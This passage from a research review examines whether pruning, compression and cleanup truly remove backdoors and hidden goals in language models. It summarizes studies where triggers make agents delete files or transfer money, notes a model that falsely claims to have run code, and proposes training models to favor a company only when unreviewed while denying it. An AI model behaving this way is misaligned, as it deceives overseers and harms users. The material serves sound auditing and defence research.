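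Both methods preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning change, measured along its original direction, so rounding did not weaken the preference by erasing the update. Randomly rearranging the rounding errors within small groups of weights changed the preference to anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. A hidden preference can evidently be more fragile than an open one, but hiding may not be the cause. The models with an open preference reached the same strength within 20 training steps, while those with a hidden one trained for three passes through 7,500 examples, so the two updates probably differed in other ways too.

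### Suppression and removal

A compressed model that no longer shows a behavior may still contain most of what produced it. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this on backdoors planted with low-rank corrections. The main one made Qwen2.5-0.5B output a malicious command when a request ended in a particular code comment. The defense removes one direction u from the output of each correction B × A:

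B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

For each matrix, they chose u as the direction in which adding a trigger changed the output most. This cut the average attack success rate over 20 endings from 60% to zero. They then merged the result into the model and trained it on five examples of the backdoor.

| Starting point | Attack success after one pass | After two passes | Error in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
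| Six rounds of removal, from both B and A | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Original model, never backdoored | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Model trained only on harmless examples | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

After one pass, the repaired model had relearned the backdoor, while the original model hadn't yet learned it. By the second pass, the test no longer showed a difference between them, because five examples are enough to plant this backdoor from scratch. As with unlearned languages, relearning speed means little without a comparison to the original model.

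The remaining directions mattered more than the amount of weight left. Shuffling or rotating the columns of B kept the correction the same size, but the model then relearned no faster than the original. After six rounds of removal, the trigger's effect on the correction's output fell to about 12%, and the model no longer relearned faster than the original. So the backdoor was spread over several directions, although its output had depended on one of them. Pruning four of the correction's eight channels by activity also reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the backdoor still returned after one pass.

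It is less clear that the removed direction belonged to the backdoor. Adding a harmless phrase such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction, and removing that direction also stopped the backdoor. After the removal, the model predicted harmless text only slightly better than with the whole correction deleted (perplexity 23.3 against 24.6, where lower is better). A version repaired with help from a harmless correction had a perplexity of 6.5. The defense may therefore have removed much of the useful training too, in which case the backdoor wasn't separable.

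In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied how backdoors fade in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses software tools. The triggers included a city, a language and a range of internet addresses, and the responses included deleting files and transferring money. The researchers planted one backdoor and then another, and trained the model to ignore the second, which they treated as the only one the defender knew about.

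Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the first trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the first trigger never kept its original action. This fits the idea that a backdoor contains a detector that feeds other parts of the network, since new training could redirect the detector's signal without destroying it. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the surviving backdoors.

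When the researchers instead trained models to recognize the second trigger and decline, all three models they checked stopped carrying out the attack but announced the trigger every time. A model can therefore recognize a trigger without acting on it, though the training taught the models to do this by having them announce the trigger and then continue with the user's task. In one model that had stopped responding to its original trigger, words related to that trigger still appeared in the middle layers. These words aren't firm evidence that the detector survived, because before the cleanup they had also appeared in the same model for a harmless address.

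To test removal without retraining, Nadaf added the misaligned directions back to the model's activity in increasing amounts. If an edit had removed the disposition, the model should have needed a larger amount to misbehave. It needed the same amount as before, and about 97% of the direction had formed again inside the space that the edit was supposed to clear, so other parts of the network evidently still produced it.

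Relearning can also expose a behavior that ordinary tests miss. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on open examples of a suspected behavior while updating only a random part of the trainable weights. Seven AuditBench models learned behaviors related to their hidden ones more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did. The difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of those weights could change.

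The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Updating 5% of the correction's weights brought out 64% as much of this behavior as updating all of them. It brought out neither of two behaviors that the model wasn't known to have. Because Kane and colleagues chose the weights at random, the result shows that the tendency was already present, but not where in the network it was.

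Fast relearning therefore means that something useful to the behavior survived. It could be the trigger detector, the response, the link between them, or a general tendency that makes the response easier to learn. Teaching the model the old response with a new trigger, and a new response with the old trigger, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed below, and all its numbers are illustrative. It would test whether a hidden goal has its own parts of the network, and whether spare capacity makes this possible.

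Researchers would train three groups of small transformers from scratch. The first would learn to favor an invented company's products when the context implies that nobody will review the answer, and to stay neutral and deny any preference otherwise. The second would favor the company equally often but say so. The third would have no such aim. Models in every group would also learn a harmless skill, such as converting measurements into an invented unit. The skill should be taught with as few examples as the aim, be about as hard to learn, and also depend on context.

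The harmless skill is necessary because compression especially weakens rare abilities, even harmless ones. *ACE-Compression* (2026) finds that rare and context-dependent abilities weaken before common ones, and *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) finds that capabilities decline in no fixed order. If pruning leaves 30% of the aim, 30% of the skill and 95% of the ordinary task, rarity explains the loss of the aim just as well as concealment does.

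The experiment would vary only width, for example from 256 to 2,048 numbers per token, with the same depth and data and several training runs at each width. The ordinary task should be easy enough for models of every width to learn well. But learning the aim or the skill should slightly lower the narrowest models' performance on that task, because otherwise the experiment never reaches a capacity limit.

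The researchers would then prune each model by several rankings: least active neurons, smallest weights, random neurons, and the neurons or directions that matter most to the aim and least to the ordinary task. They would also remove the neurons that matter most to the ordinary task, while sparing those needed to read any text. At each of about ten pruning levels, the model would choose between two products, so the researchers would not have to judge broken text. They would measure how much of the aim remains, using the equally pruned third group as the floor. They would check the choice itself because *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning can reverse what a circuit does while standard measures show little damage.

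The table gives retention of the aim followed by retention of the ordinary task.

| Hypothesis | Expected when pruning targets the aim | Expected when pruning targets the ordinary task | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 5% / 97% | 95% / 50% | 50% / 50% when pruning targets the ordinary task |
| Full sharing | 60% / 60% | 50% / 50% | 5% / 97% when pruning targets the aim |
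| Detector feeding shared machinery | 5% / 97% | 50% / 50% | 95% / 50% when pruning targets the ordinary task |

If no ranking of neurons for pruning can weaken the hidden goal without harming the ordinary task equally, that would be evidence that the goal has neither separate parts nor a detector. This conclusion would be reliable only if the same rankings could find a backdoor that researchers had deliberately confined to known neurons.

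If pruning gives 5% / 97% in the 2,048-wide models but at best 60% / 75% at width 256, spare capacity would be a plausible reason why the aim had its own parts in the wide models. If every width gives 5% / 97%, including widths where the aim visibly competes with the ordinary task, spare capacity can't be the explanation.

If pruning weakens the open and hidden aims together, concealment probably isn't what makes the hidden aim fragile. Pruning might instead remove the concealment but leave the aim. A model that favored the company in 2% of reviewed answers might then do so in 60%, so the researchers would have to score reviewed and unreviewed answers separately.

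The last step is a relearning test on models whose aim has fallen to about 5%. The researchers would first retrain them on ordinary data, since that alone revived one pruned image backdoor, and then on a few examples of the aim at several learning rates. Suppose an equally pruned model from the third group needs 400 steps to reach half the aim's original strength. If the tested model needs 380, pruning removed nearly everything specific to the aim. If it needs 40, much of the aim survived outside the pruned parts, which would count against the claim that those parts held all of it.

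The researchers could then retrain the pruned model with either the cue or the company changed. If pruning removed only a detector, the model should quickly learn to favor the same company in response to a new cue, perhaps in 40 steps, but need about 400 to connect the old cue to a different company. If learning to favor the old company in response to a new cue also takes 400 steps, the aim itself didn't survive in the shared parts of the network, which would be evidence against the detector hypothesis.
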